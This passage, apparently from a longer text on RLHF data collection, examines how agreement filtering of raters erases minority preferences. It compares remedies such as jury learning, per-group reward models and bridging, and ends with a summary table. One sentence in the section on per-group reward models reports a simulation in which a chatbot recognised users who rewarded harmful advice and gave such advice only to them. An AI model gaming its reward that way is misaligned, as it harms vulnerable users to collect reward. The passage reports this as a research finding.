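Selecting raters for agreement can remove legitimate minority views along with mistakes. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a blunt style of advice and 20% prefer a gentle one. A company asks five random people about each pair of answers and keeps three matching votes. The gentle answer gets three or more votes only about 6% of the time, so the minority's share of the kept votes falls from 20% to about 6%. In the kept data, the raters also appear to agree perfectly. HelpSteer2 used graded scores and called in extra raters only when the first three disagreed strongly, so its filtering was milder but still favored the majority view. Wang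 and colleagues acknowledge that raters may differ because of personal preference rather than misunderstanding.

This objection is weak for questions with a correct answer. If one rater in five thinks a round cake pan holds as much as a much larger rectangular one, removing that opinion loses nothing of value. A developer could filter for agreement only on factual questions, but many prompts mix fact and taste, as when someone asks how to tell a parent about a diagnosis.

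Developers can also drop contested pairs instead of labeling them with the majority's choice, so that these pairs don't train the assistant to favor either side. But the assistant still has to answer such prompts, and it will do so with habits it learned from the pairs that were labeled with the majority's choice.

Keeping every vote doesn't solve this either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models favored one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed, even if the models had trained on each person's label separately. So a company could keep all the minority's votes in its dataset and still train a reward model that doesn't reflect their views.

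A more promising approach is to judge raters by whether they agree with themselves rather than with others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring this, for example by showing people the same pair again later or with different wording. Weighting raters this way would take weight away from the one who clicked at random without penalizing the careful rater from earlier who always chose the short answer. The same measurements could separate variation caused by careless answers from lasting differences between people.

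SciArena showed that such repeat tests are practical, but each repeated pair uses a vote that could have gone to a new pair. Consistency also doesn't show that a rater is right, since Ben and Cal, who always chose the longer answer, would get perfect scores.

### Training on disagreement

A representative sample gives each group its proper share of the votes. If half of an assistant's users are over 45 but only 200 of 1,000 raters are, a company can correct the imbalance by counting each older rater's vote 2.5 times and each younger rater's vote 0.625 times. The weighted result is only about as precise as 640 votes from a balanced sample. Weighting also assumes that the older people who signed up resemble those who didn't.

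The best evidence for this approach is PRISM's finding that mixed groups chose better for the US population than all-male groups. But a balanced sample doesn't by itself protect minorities, because a mildly annoyed majority can still outvote people who care greatly, as in the Pell Grant example.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets developers explicitly choose whose judgments count. A model learns to predict how each rater would label a new text. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury. For an answer about fasting, that might be twelve people, six of whom have diabetes. The program repeatedly draws matching juries and reports their typical verdict. When practitioners chose juries for classifying toxic comments, the verdicts differed from the usual ones in 14% of cases. This shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but not that the resulting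 decisions were better. Jung and colleagues cite the method to support keeping disagreement as useful information.

The jurors' votes are predictions, and they will be inaccurate for people who labeled only a few texts. The method can't be used with HH-RLHF, since that dataset doesn't record who made each choice. Someone also has to decide who sits on the jury, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

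A developer can instead train a reward model for each group, or adapt one to each person. An assistant could then give the two mourners from earlier different condolence messages. Both approaches require more data and personal information, and they remove a safeguard. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot that could recognize the few users who rewarded harmful advice gave such advice only to them.

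Bridging uses separate predictions for each group to find answers that several groups accept. Suppose two groups' reward models give one answer scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and both give another answer 0.6. If the first group makes up 80% of users, the first answer has the higher weighted average, 0.76 to 0.60. Ranking each answer by its lower score puts the second answer ahead. As with Community Notes, this rule can rank a correct answer low because one group rejects it.

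Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind tested a related idea on a trained model in 2022. Their system wrote statements about contested public questions, predicted how much each member of a small group would agree with them, and picked one with broad predicted support. Participants preferred its statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' views, those members were more likely to object, so the statements weren't just vague enough to suit everyone. However, the task was to find common ground, and an assistant often has to give an accurate answer that some users won't like.

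### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Damage it addresses | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and training raters | Random errors and lack of skill | Wang and colleagues trained an assistant with specialists' ratings and raised its ArenaHard score from 62.4 to 87.0, without an unscreened comparison group | Expert pay, reviews and discarded ratings |
| Weighting by estimated reliability | Random or adversarial votes, but not a bias most raters share | Huang and colleagues raised a small assistant's score from 43.7% to 46.6%, with mixed results elsewhere | Records of who rated what, and many votes per rater |
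| Separate ratings and rubrics | Unclear questions and some surface cues | HelpSteer2's reward model did well, but several other things had changed | Longer tasks and experts' time to write criteria |
| Tools for checking answers | Errors that raters can't see | Zhuo and colleagues found that 13 of 15 AI judges predicted votes better with execution results | Software and more time per vote |
| Removing uninformative items | Arbitrary votes | Jung and colleagues found winners chosen for 79% of greetings | Little, if the filter is narrow |
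| Frozen reference pairs | Changing standards, but not a constant bias | Chen and colleagues cut the drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month | Repeated votes on old answers |
| Representative samples | An unbalanced pool | PRISM's mixed groups made choices that suited the US population better than all-male groups did | Recruitment, and less precision after weighting |
| Juries, group models and bridging | Loss of minority views | Bakker and colleagues' system wrote statements that people preferred to human opinions | Personal data, and a decision about whose approval counts |
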